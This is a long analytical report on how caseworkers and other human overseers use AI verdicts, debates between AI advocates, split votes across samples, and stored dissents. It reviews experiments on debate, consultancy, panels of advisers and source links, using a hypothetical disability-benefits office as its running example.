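*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested written arguments and a model that was usually right. In the first of its two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, and they told people that the adviser was correct most of the time.

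People first answered alone, with 55% accuracy, and gave the probability that they were right. Half of them then read two arguments the chatbot had written, one for each option. Next, everyone questioned the chatbot for as long as they liked and answered again. In a benefits office, showing people both arguments would be like commissioning a counterargument for every file a caseworker reviews.

Final accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting the model's direct answer every time would have scored 75%. People who had not read the arguments did significantly worse than that, but the shortfall among those who had could be due to chance.

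The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong. People who had read them were right more often on those questions, and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions where the model was right. This is better than the result of the hotel experiment, where the gains and losses were equal. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes the finding more likely to be a fluke.

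Even with this help, people usually answered wrongly when the model was wrong. Across both groups, they answered correctly in 72 of those 192 cases, or 37.5%. It follows that they were right in about 82% of the other cases. The researchers read the 72 conversations to find out how people had avoided the mistake. In 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to the right answer and stuck to it, so the person could succeed by agreeing with it. In 40, people got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it from several angles, or both. The rest were mostly slips and lucky guesses.

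People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. At the average shift, someone who began undecided would have ended up 74% sure of that answer after reading both arguments, and 83% sure otherwise. Since the model was right three times in four, this caution had a cost, which appears in the Brier score, a measure of how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. The published figures fit the version that adds the squared errors for both options. If p is the probability a person gives to the correct option, the other option gets 1 − p, and:

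Brier score = (1 − p)² + (1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure of the right answer scores 0.02, someone who says 50% scores 0.5, and someone who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores 1.62. People who had read both arguments averaged 0.376, significantly worse than the 0.329 averaged by people who had not.

For comparison, someone who put 75% on the model's answer every time would have scored 0.375 without reading any of the arguments. Recchia and colleagues say the gap arose because people who had not read the arguments were more confident in a model that was usually right, though the groups were about equally accurate. They add that the gap may not appear in other conditions. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have made scores worse.

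### Two advocates or one

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI advocates argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

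*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the advocates could read a text that the judge could not see. But in 2024, a large study with AI judges found that without this information gap, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

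Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In the debate version, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. In the consultancy version, one copy argued for an assigned side, so it was right about half the time. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each version.

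After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% before. After a consultancy, they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. The advantage of debate came mostly from people with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. For sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not significant.

Much of the difference came from lone advocates talking people out of correct answers. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. These scores probably use the more common scale, which counts only one option, so they are not comparable with the scores for GPT-3.5's readers.

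Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have weak opinions, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The study involved 507 people in five experiments, but the main comparison is between 92 who read a debate and 80 who took part in a consultancy.

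Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancies, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

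The pattern of switches is the best evidence in this experiment. The final scores are weaker evidence, since 57.6% of 92 people is within the margin of error of guessing. The two groups also started 10 points apart by chance, and the gap of about 9 points between their final scores could easily be chance too.

Combining separate judgments seemed to help more than discussion. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, and 65.3% of these groups reached the right answer. When people discussed the debate instead, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, though their confidence rose. An office that wants a second opinion on a difficult refusal might do better to ask two more caseworkers separately than to call a meeting.

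### When a model reads both sides

An office with too few caseworkers might want another AI model to read the two arguments and decide which files need human attention. Carro and colleagues tested models as judges of debates between stronger models. Of the five commercial judges tested without special instructions, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate, from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the other three changed little. All three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%.

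One possible reason is that these models, unlike the human judges, often knew the answer already. They started with much higher accuracy, so they had less to learn from a debate and more room to be misled by it. A model checking benefit claims wouldn't already know the answer, because its training can't have included the claimant's file.

The researchers also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate before giving a final answer. They instructed some judges to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one, which created majorities and minorities. On panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, those in the minority were much more likely to change their answer than those in the majority. Minority judges who were right abandoned the right answer more often than those who were wrong adopted it (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% versus 8.6% in panels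 of seven).

Lack of confidence does not explain this, because in the panels of three the correct minority judges had reported more confidence than the incorrect ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges held on to the false belief more firmly when told to start from it.

Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges gave up the right answer, while 27.8% of incorrect ones switched to it. Panels of three showed the same tendency, but their contrast with single-model panels was not statistically significant. The mixed panels also gave each judge an invented personal background, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the backgrounds.

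If a benefits office let its 20 samples discuss the disability claim, the panel would consist of copies of the same model. If they behaved like these judges, the discussion would be more likely to remove a correct dissent than a mistaken one. This is another reason to store each sample's answer before any discussion.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Debate clearly beat consultancy on COVID-19 claims, while two opposing arguments gave no clear gain over GPT-3.5's answers. Much of this difference may come from the experiments' different baselines. A consultant that argues the wrong side half the time usefully gives researchers as many wrong cases as right ones. But on a yes-or-no question its position is no more reliable than a coin toss, so no office should adopt such a system.

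The benefits office's realistic alternative to showing both sides is to show a usually correct verdict and the reasoning behind it. Researchers call this open consultancy, because the AI chooses which side to argue. Recchia and colleagues, who used a form of it as their baseline, wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges had done better with another method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

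The COVID-19 data allow a rough estimate of how debate would compare with a better adviser, because Rahman and colleagues report the results separately for consultants who argued the right side and the wrong one. People ended up with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, and in about 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant were right with probability p, the expected accuracy would be:

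accuracy = 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

If the single adviser is right 50% of the time (p = 50%), this gives people an accuracy of about 60%, as in the experiment. Their accuracy rises to 72% when p is 75%, and to 82% when p is 95%. People achieved 70% after debate, so they do better with the single adviser once it is right more than about 70% of the time.

This estimate assumes that people would treat a reliable adviser as they treated an unreliable one. They would probably learn to trust it more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The estimate also assumes that accuracy with debate would stay at 70%, although a system that knows the answer more often might also argue for it better. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that debate would do worse than a good adviser. But it does show that an office can learn very little from debate's 10-point advantage over a consultant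 that is right half the time about whether to show the contrary case beside a verdict that is usually correct.

### How accurate the verdicts already are

The same contrary case can help one office and harm another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that caseworkers review 1,000 verdicts. When they see only the verdict and its reasoning, they accept 96% of the correct verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. When they also see the contrary case, those rates fall to 92% and 60%. Acceptance of wrong verdicts therefore falls five times as much as acceptance of correct ones, which is a better ratio than in the hotel experiment, where unchanged accuracy implies a ratio of only 1.5.

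| Share of verdicts that are correct | Extra errors caught | Extra correct verdicts rejected | Right decisions without the contrary case | Right decisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 30 | 770 | 790 |
| 95% | 10 | 38 | 922 | 894 |

If 75% of 1,000 verdicts are accurate, there are 250 mistakes to find, and showing caseworkers the contrary case leads to 20 more right decisions overall. If 95% are accurate, there are only 50 mistakes to find and 950 correct verdicts to doubt, so the contrary case leads to 28 fewer right decisions, even though the caseworkers read it just as well.

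In general, if verdicts are correct with probability p, showing the contrary case increases the number of right decisions only when:

(fall in acceptance of wrong verdicts) / (fall in acceptance of correct verdicts) > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is 3 when p is 75% and 19 when p is 95%. With a ratio of five, as in the example, the contrary case stops helping once the verdicts are more than about 83% accurate. A supplier that improves its model could therefore make the contrary case harmful, even if its wording stays the same, unless caseworkers also become better at telling good objections from bad.

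The result changes if the office shows dissent only where the samples disagree. Suppose that in the more accurate office, 100 of the 1,000 files have split votes, and that these include 25 of the 50 wrong verdicts. If overseers see the contrary case on those 100 files, they catch five extra errors and lose three correct verdicts, a small net gain. If they also see it on the other 900, they catch another five errors but lose another 35 correct verdicts. Nearly all the lost verdicts are in files where the samples agreed and the office would have had to commission the objection.

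Counting right decisions also treats every mistake as equally bad. If the 1,000 verdicts are all refusals, catching an extra error gives someone a benefit she is entitled to, while overturning a correct refusal pays someone who does not qualify. Showing the contrary case on every file in the more accurate office leads to 3.8 wrong payments for each wrongful refusal it prevents. An office might reasonably accept that trade-off, particularly if a wrongful refusal leaves someone without enough to live on.

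Participants in these experiments had to answer using only the information in front of them, so any doubt about a correct verdict could become an error. But a caseworker who is unsure about the walking test can telephone the physiotherapist or ask for a second examination before deciding. Doubt about a correct refusal would then usually just delay the decision, and the number of correct verdicts lost could be much lower than in the example.

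### Evidence that readers can check

A one-sided argument can persuade people whether or not it is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI model called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Some of its responses gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answer.

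| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the useful comparison is between the rows. An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, a combination that none of the arguments in the other experiments clearly produced.

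Even so, if the table's figures held at other accuracy rates, people would make more right decisions with sources alone than with an explanation alone only when the model was right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, an explanation alone would be better. For a model that is right 95% of the time, giving both would be the best of the four options, and people would be right about 77% of the time. That is still far below the 95% they would reach by accepting every answer, though they would probably trust such a model more than they trusted Theta.

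The sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but ignored them. Some of this gap may reflect who was more careful to begin with, because people chose whether to click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. A benefits office could meet that standard by linking each point in the contrary case to the page of the file it relies on, so that the caseworker can open the physiotherapist's letter at the sentence about lying down.

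Contradictions also helped people notice mistakes. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at roughly half (about 213 million of 430 million). People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not randomize which explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. The result fits the conversations with GPT-3.5, in which many of the people who avoided its mistakes had caught it contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working with models that are wrong but consistent.

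For the benefits office, contradictions between samples may be more promising than those within a single sample. If one sample states that the claimant can repeat the walk and another quotes the letter to show that they can't, the caseworker can settle the point by reading the letter, even if each sample is internally consistent.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues found that giving people the chance to check is not always enough. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same four kinds of subject. The freelancers first estimated the answer alone, then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

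The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, about the same as a separate group of ten who did the research without any AI. On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a second wave that paid a bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe. People may have become surer of the whole answer each time they confirmed any part of it.

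A caseworker could fall into the same habit with the disability claim. She might confirm that the assessor was qualified, that the examination happened on the stated date and that the claimant did walk 200 metres, and feel surer of the refusal each time. None of this shows that the claimant can walk that far reliably. GPT-4's lists often had the same weakness, since experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The argument in the six minority samples is more specific, and an experiment that gave people this kind of objection before they began their research would better test what the office needs to know.

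## When does visible disagreement confuse overseers?

Most of the experiments on contrary arguments gave people one argument against a verdict. An office that draws 20 samples could also show the caseworker how many supported each verdict. She would then see disagreement on many files, including many the system had decided correctly.

### How often a good panel splits

Sasahara and colleagues call a panel visibly split when at least two advisers stand on each side of a yes-or-no question. They leave out lone dissenters, since a single adviser's slip is enough to produce one. Suppose that K advisers answer independently, and that each is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. For a panel of four or more, the chance of a visible split is:

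P(split) = 1 − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p) − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q)

The first term after the 1 is the chance that all the advisers, or all but one, are right. The second is the chance that all, or all but one, are wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the first term is 0.9¹⁹ × (20 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 0.39, and the second is practically zero. The panel therefore splits about 61% of the time, even though its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the panel splits about 99% of the time, and its majority is still right about 95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the panel splits less than 2% of the time, so very easy files would still look unanimous.

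The formula is exact for repeated samples from one model, as long as the office doesn't change the model, instruction or settings. In the disability claim, where the model grants the benefit in 30% of runs, almost every batch of 20 samples would contain both grants and refusals, whether or not refusal is the right decision.

As a panel of better-than-chance advisers grows, a split and a correct majority both become almost certain, but at different speeds. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of no split by roughly p and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq). These factors are equal when p is 80%. A split therefore eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if p is below 80%, but never if p is 80% or higher. This first happens with six advisers at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%.

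Advisers can split and still reach a correct majority. With 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, both happen together about 89% of the time. Adding more advisers would make the majority even more reliable, so the crossing point is no reason to stop at 14. The calculation also doesn't measure confusion, since it involves no human readers.

An office can't simply use its advisers' average accuracy either. If advisers are right 51% of the time on half the claims and 89% on the other half, their average is 70%. A panel of 14 would then have a correct majority on 76% of the claims and a visible split on 73%, whereas at a uniform 70%, splits would be more common than correct majorities. Correlated errors also make splits less common, which means fewer false alarms but also fewer warnings. In simulations of 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, they reduced splits from 95% of questions to about 83% or 63%, depending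 on the strength of the correlation.

### Panels of one, three and five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers. They recruited 348 people through a crowdsourcing site and ran the study in Japanese. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, each right on 35 of the 50 cases. A language model turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. People answered alone, read the advisers' answers one after another, and then answered again.

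The comparison of panel sizes involved 260 of these people, in groups of 26 to 32. They were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. In the income task, average accuracy after the advice was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the medians were 64% and 68%. Both gains were statistically significant, but panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five advisers did not significantly improve on one in any task, although the difference was close to significant in the dating task, and a modest gain could easily go undetected in groups this small.

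The next table covers cases in which at least two of three advisers contradicted the person's first answer. It shows how often people kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong, and how often they switched when the majority was right.

| Task | Kept correct answer, unanimous panel | Kept correct answer, split panel | Switched to correct advice, unanimous panel | Switched to correct advice, split panel |
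|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People rejected wrong advice much more often when the panel was split, but they also rejected much more good advice. Their final accuracy on these contested cases was 6 to 9 percentage points lower with a split panel than with a unanimous one.

Some of the extra resistance to split panels may be due to the cases themselves rather than the dissent. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize which cases divided the advisers. Splits arose wherever the trees disagreed, which tends to happen on harder cases. In the income and dating tasks, people were also less confident about those cases before they saw any advice.

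With five advisers, a four-to-one vote still improved people's accuracy in all three tasks. A three-to-two vote did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, and it significantly lowered confidence in the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too much conflicting information. One participant who had three advisers wrote, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me."

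A less worrying explanation is that the advisers did poorly on these cases and so had less to teach, since at most three of five advisers can be right when they split three to two. The amount of reading can't fully explain the result, because people in these groups read five explanations on every case, however the vote went. When the researchers asked participants at the end whether the AI had confused them, those with five advisers gave much the same ratings as those with one, though a question about the whole session could miss confusion on a handful of cases.

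The remaining 88 people saw three advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. These human features did not significantly change accuracy or how much people relied on the panel. An office would therefore have little reason to present its minority samples as a human character.

### Agreement may persuade more than dissent warns

Comparing unanimous panels with split ones mixes the effect of showing agreement with the effect of showing conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by comparing each display with one that hid the advisers' individual views. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both together. Everyone saw the verdict based on both, and half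 also saw the two separate verdicts.

The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was right. Yet when the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them had almost no effect. Acceptance of correct advice was 69.4% with the conflict shown and 68.8% with it hidden, and rejection of wrong advice was 46.7% and 46.2%.

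This suggests that the gap between unanimous and split panels in Tsuchiya and Baba's table may come partly from unanimity making people less critical, rather than from dissent making them more so. For the benefits office, "20 to 0" could be the riskiest vote to display, because a caseworker who sees it may be less likely to notice that every sample relied on a mistaken report.

However, the photograph verdicts tended to favour the seller's price, so people may have discounted them when they conflicted with the specifications. The display also didn't indicate what a conflict meant, and the researchers didn't record whether people looked at the separate verdicts. In most real systems, agreement does carry some information, so some extra trust when verdicts agree would be reasonable.

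### A second opinion on every case, or on request

A conflicting opinion had a clearer effect when it came from a separate adviser. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right on 15 of them. In the first of three experiments, which had 428 participants, some also saw another person's verdict on each review, without reasons. That verdict matched the model's about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

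All three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the model's verdict, but they also rejected correct advice more often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Even in the group with the fewest disagreements, people accepted wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often and correct advice about 6 points less often. At that two-to-one ratio, second opinions would help only if the model were right less than about two thirds of the time. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the expected effect is a drop in accuracy of about 1.6 points.

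The second experiment, with 516 people, labelled the same second opinions as coming from either another person or another AI model. The label had no significant main effect on reliance or accuracy. In two of the four versions, people who saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than those who didn't. An office would therefore gain little by presenting an AI's dissent as a colleague's, at least for bare verdicts.

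The third experiment had 336 participants, and those with access to a second opinion had to click a button to see it. Only 31 of the people whose second opinions usually matched the model ever clicked it. Lu and colleagues compared these 31 with similar people who had no such button. The 31 accepted 47% of wrong advice, while the comparison group accepted 61%, and they did not reject significantly more correct advice. The 44 people who requested second opinions that usually contradicted the model did reject more correct advice.

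Asking may help because people sometimes sense when the model is wrong. They requested opinions slightly more often on reviews the model got wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may still have differed from those who didn't, even after matching on education and similar traits. Across everyone who had the button, including those who never used it, people still rejected correct advice more often than the group without it.

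Participants in the first experiment also may not have worked carefully. The median person finished in 176 seconds, which leaves less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Many must have skimmed the reviews and used the two verdicts as a shortcut. But in the used-car experiment, people had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. A conscientious caseworker might use a second opinion better than a hurried crowd worker, but a caseworker with a long queue might not.

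### What is known about doctors and lawyers

No published experiment appears to have had doctors, judges or other professionals make decisions with several AI advisers that disagreed with one another. Legal research is especially sparse. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys research on legal AI and finds four kinds of study: false statements by general models, errors in commercial research tools, preferences between AI and human answers, and checks of citations. None of them covers displayed disagreement.

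In medicine, the nearest evidence involves a single AI that contradicts the doctor. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded 1,300 assessments of ear images, and in 499 of them the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those cases. Professors accepted it in 66% and senior residents in 84%, so experienced clinicians may be harder to sway. When clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. With an AI this accurate, a second adviser that encouraged more rejections could easily have led to more wrong diagnoses.

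Doctors report being put off by long or contradictory AI reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) examined 50 cases in which physicians rejected the reasoning of an AI that could use search tools and calculators. Some of that reasoning was so long and disjointed that they found it unreliable and slow to read. In four cases the AI had not resolved a contradiction between its tools, such as a calculator result indicating high risk and a guideline recommending conservative treatment. These cases show why physicians distrusted the reasoning, but not whether the contradictions led to worse diagnoses. The physicians may have been right to distrust an AI that had not dealt with conflicting evidence.

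*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends showing such conflicts to clinicians as signs of uncertainty instead of presenting an apparent consensus. This advice is sensible, but it does not come from a test on clinicians. Disagreement would hardly be new to them. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of expert readings of chest X-rays, human readers disagreed about findings 31.8% of the time, and three AI models disagreed with one another 33.8% of the time. But the models agreed much more often than the human readers did about collapsed lungs, so a doctor could be wrong to take the models' agreement as a sign that such a case is clear.

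### Telling three effects apart

At least three things could make a caseworker slower or less certain after seeing a split vote, and they require different remedies.

The first is reading load, the time and effort needed to read the material and reconcile it. Twenty one-page samples would overwhelm someone with five minutes per file, even if the samples all agreed. Conflict adds to the work. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, every second opinion was a single verdict, so the amount of extra reading was always the same. Yet only the two groups where disagreement was common took significantly longer than people without second opinions. A shorter summary would reduce the reading, but overseers might still have the harder job of deciding who is right.

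A narrow vote is a good reason to doubt a verdict. A majority of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time is right about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six. A caseworker who trusts an eight-to-six verdict less is reading the evidence properly, and an office that hid the vote count to restore her confidence would make her judgement worse.

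False balance arises when a weak minority case gets as much space as a strong majority case, and the reader infers that the two are about equally likely to be right. If 19 samples refuse a disability claim and one grants it after misreading the date on the physiotherapist's letter, giving each side half a page would make a clear case look open. Equal space isn't always misleading, since a lone sample may have found the decisive point, but it doesn't show how likely the verdict is to be right.

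None of these experiments varied the space given to each side while holding the vote constant, so the size of this effect is unknown. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, people who read one argument for each answer moved less towards an answer that was usually right. False balance could explain that, but so could the content of the arguments or the extra reading.

An office could separate the three effects by testing caseworkers on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The caseworkers would read each verdict, state how likely it was to be right, and then accept or reject it. Researchers would change one feature of the display at a time.

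| Effect | What changes | What stays the same | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading load | Total length of the text | Vote, accuracy of the verdicts, each side's share of the text | Longer texts make decisions slower or less accurate |
| Justified doubt | Vote margin | Total length, each side's share of the text | Confidence falls about as much as accuracy does |
| False balance | Minority's share of the text | Vote, accuracy of the verdicts, total length | Confidence falls although the verdicts are just as likely to be right |

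Suppose, using invented figures, that verdicts are right 95% of the time when the vote is 18 to 2 and 65% of the time when it is 11 to 9. If caseworkers estimate 94% and 66%, their doubt about the narrow votes is justified. The researchers then give the two dissenting samples half of the page instead of a tenth, and the caseworkers' confidence in the 18-to-2 verdicts drops to 80%. The vote and the length are the same, so the 14-point drop comes from the new layout.

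Even then, the dissenting argument might have persuaded people because it was good. To check this, the researchers would compare caseworkers' confidence in right and wrong verdicts. If the extra space lowers confidence mainly in the wrong ones, caseworkers are learning from the argument. If it lowers confidence equally in both, they are probably reacting to the space itself.

Mishra and colleagues' method could also be used to test whether doubt is justified. The researchers could choose files on which narrow and wide votes are equally accurate, and tell the caseworkers so. Any remaining doubt about narrow votes would then be unjustified. Without that information, caseworkers could reasonably interpret a narrow vote as they usually would.

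Varying the time limit would help show whether reading load is the problem. Half of the caseworkers could have the few minutes they normally get, and the other half could take as long as they wanted. If accuracy with the longer texts recovered without the limit, the main problem would be lack of time. If confidence stayed too low even without the limit, more time would not be enough, and the office would have to change how it presents the minority reasoning.

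## What does a stored dissent offer the people affected and later reviewers?

A caseworker with a long queue may have good reason not to read the six samples that would have granted the disability claim. But once the claimant receives the refusal letter, she probably has weeks to decide whether to appeal, and reading the samples can no longer mislead anyone into a wrong verdict. The tribunal that hears her appeal could also use the record, as could an auditor who examines the office's work a year later.

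### The claimant's appeal

Suppose the letter's only reason for refusing her claim is that an assessor saw her walk 200 metres. She might dispute the assessor's account, which is a weak argument because she did walk the distance. The six samples contain a better argument, the point about reliable walking, and she could ask her physiotherapist for a second letter about it. The 14 samples with a refusal verdict would help her too, because some may include reasons for rejecting the first letter, and she could prepare a reply.

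She could also complain about how the office reached its decision. If the refusal letter never mentions the physiotherapist, who appears six times in the system's output, the office either overlooked the evidence or had an answer and didn't give it. The 14-to-6 vote is a much weaker argument, because a refusal with that split is still more likely to be right than wrong.

A tribunal that decides the claim afresh could grant the benefit without opening the record, but it would need the record to find out what went wrong at the office. It could check whether the physiotherapist's letter reached the model, and whether the reasons in the refusal letter appear in any of the 14 samples or were added later. If the office also logs what its staff open, the tribunal could see whether the caseworker opened the dissent before signing.

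A court may have to answer an argument from a discarded sample if the claimant raises it, but otherwise nobody has to. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights obliges judges to give reasons and to deal with arguments that could decide the case, though not with every argument. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) explain in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the same right requires courts to disclose the relevant documents they hold. If the office sent the samples to the tribunal, the claimant should therefore normally see them too. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that no case law yet clarifies what these duties mean for AI systems that assist judges.

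The record could also discourage people who ought to appeal. In the invented example, 40 of the office's 100 wrongful refusals had no dissent. A claimant who reads that all 20 samples went against her may give up, even though the samples may share a mistake that a tribunal would notice.

### What thousands of records could show an auditor

An auditor can look for groups of claims in which the votes split unusually often. That alone doesn't show whether the office treats a group badly, so the auditor also needs people to decide a random sample of each group's files from scratch. The table gives invented results for an office's refusals, with 200 rechecked files per group.

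| Refused claims | Files with a split vote | Refusals found wrong on recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that vary from day to day | 30% | 12% |
| Medical letters in translation | 30% | 4% |
| Hearing loss | 5% | 12% |
| All others | 10% | 4% |

For conditions that vary, the samples often split and mistakes are common. An auditor could use the dissents to decide where to look, for example at how the model applies the word "reliably", and the office could test a clearer instruction. The samples split just as often on claims with translated letters, but those refusals are no worse than average. Awkward translations may make the samples less stable without often changing the majority. An auditor who read only the dissents would miss the errors in hearing loss claims, because the samples usually agree there and are often wrong.

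With 200 files per group, the gap between 12% and 4% is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 files per group, it would be six mistakes against two, which could easily be luck.

### Losing partly by chance

The claimant could also use the split to complain that she lost partly by chance, a complaint that doesn't depend on the physiotherapist's letter. If the office had run the model once, she would have had a three in ten chance of getting the benefit. An equally accurate model from another supplier might have granted her claim in most runs.

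Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much chance enters when developers train a model. They trained many versions of a simple statistical model in the same way, each on a different random resample of the same data, and compared the versions' predictions for each person. They call their measure self-consistency, but it has nothing to do with voting over samples, the method of the same name. It is the probability that two versions picked at random make the same prediction about a person. If B versions split into B₀ on one side and B₁ on the other, then:

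self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The result is 1 when every version agrees and about 0.5 when they divide evenly. For the 20 samples in the disability claim, the same formula gives 1 − (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or about 0.56.

Cooper and colleagues ran one test on COMPAS, a set of American records for predicting whether people will reoffend. They trained 101 versions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 18 in every 100 versions disagreed with the majority about them. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which version was used. Self-consistency was practically the same across racial groups, so an auditor who looked only for disagreements that cluster by race would have missed these unstable predictions.

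On census data about income, self-consistency was above 0.9 for most people, but predictions were less stable for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues rarely found such differences between groups. They also built a combined model that made no prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. On the income data, low agreement was again a strong sign of error. The error rate was close to 40% for the people the combined model left out and 8% for those it classified, compared with 17% for single models on everyone.

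These models are small and take little computing power to train, but a benefits office could not retrain a large language model 101 times. The closest alternative would be to run the same files through several suppliers' models.

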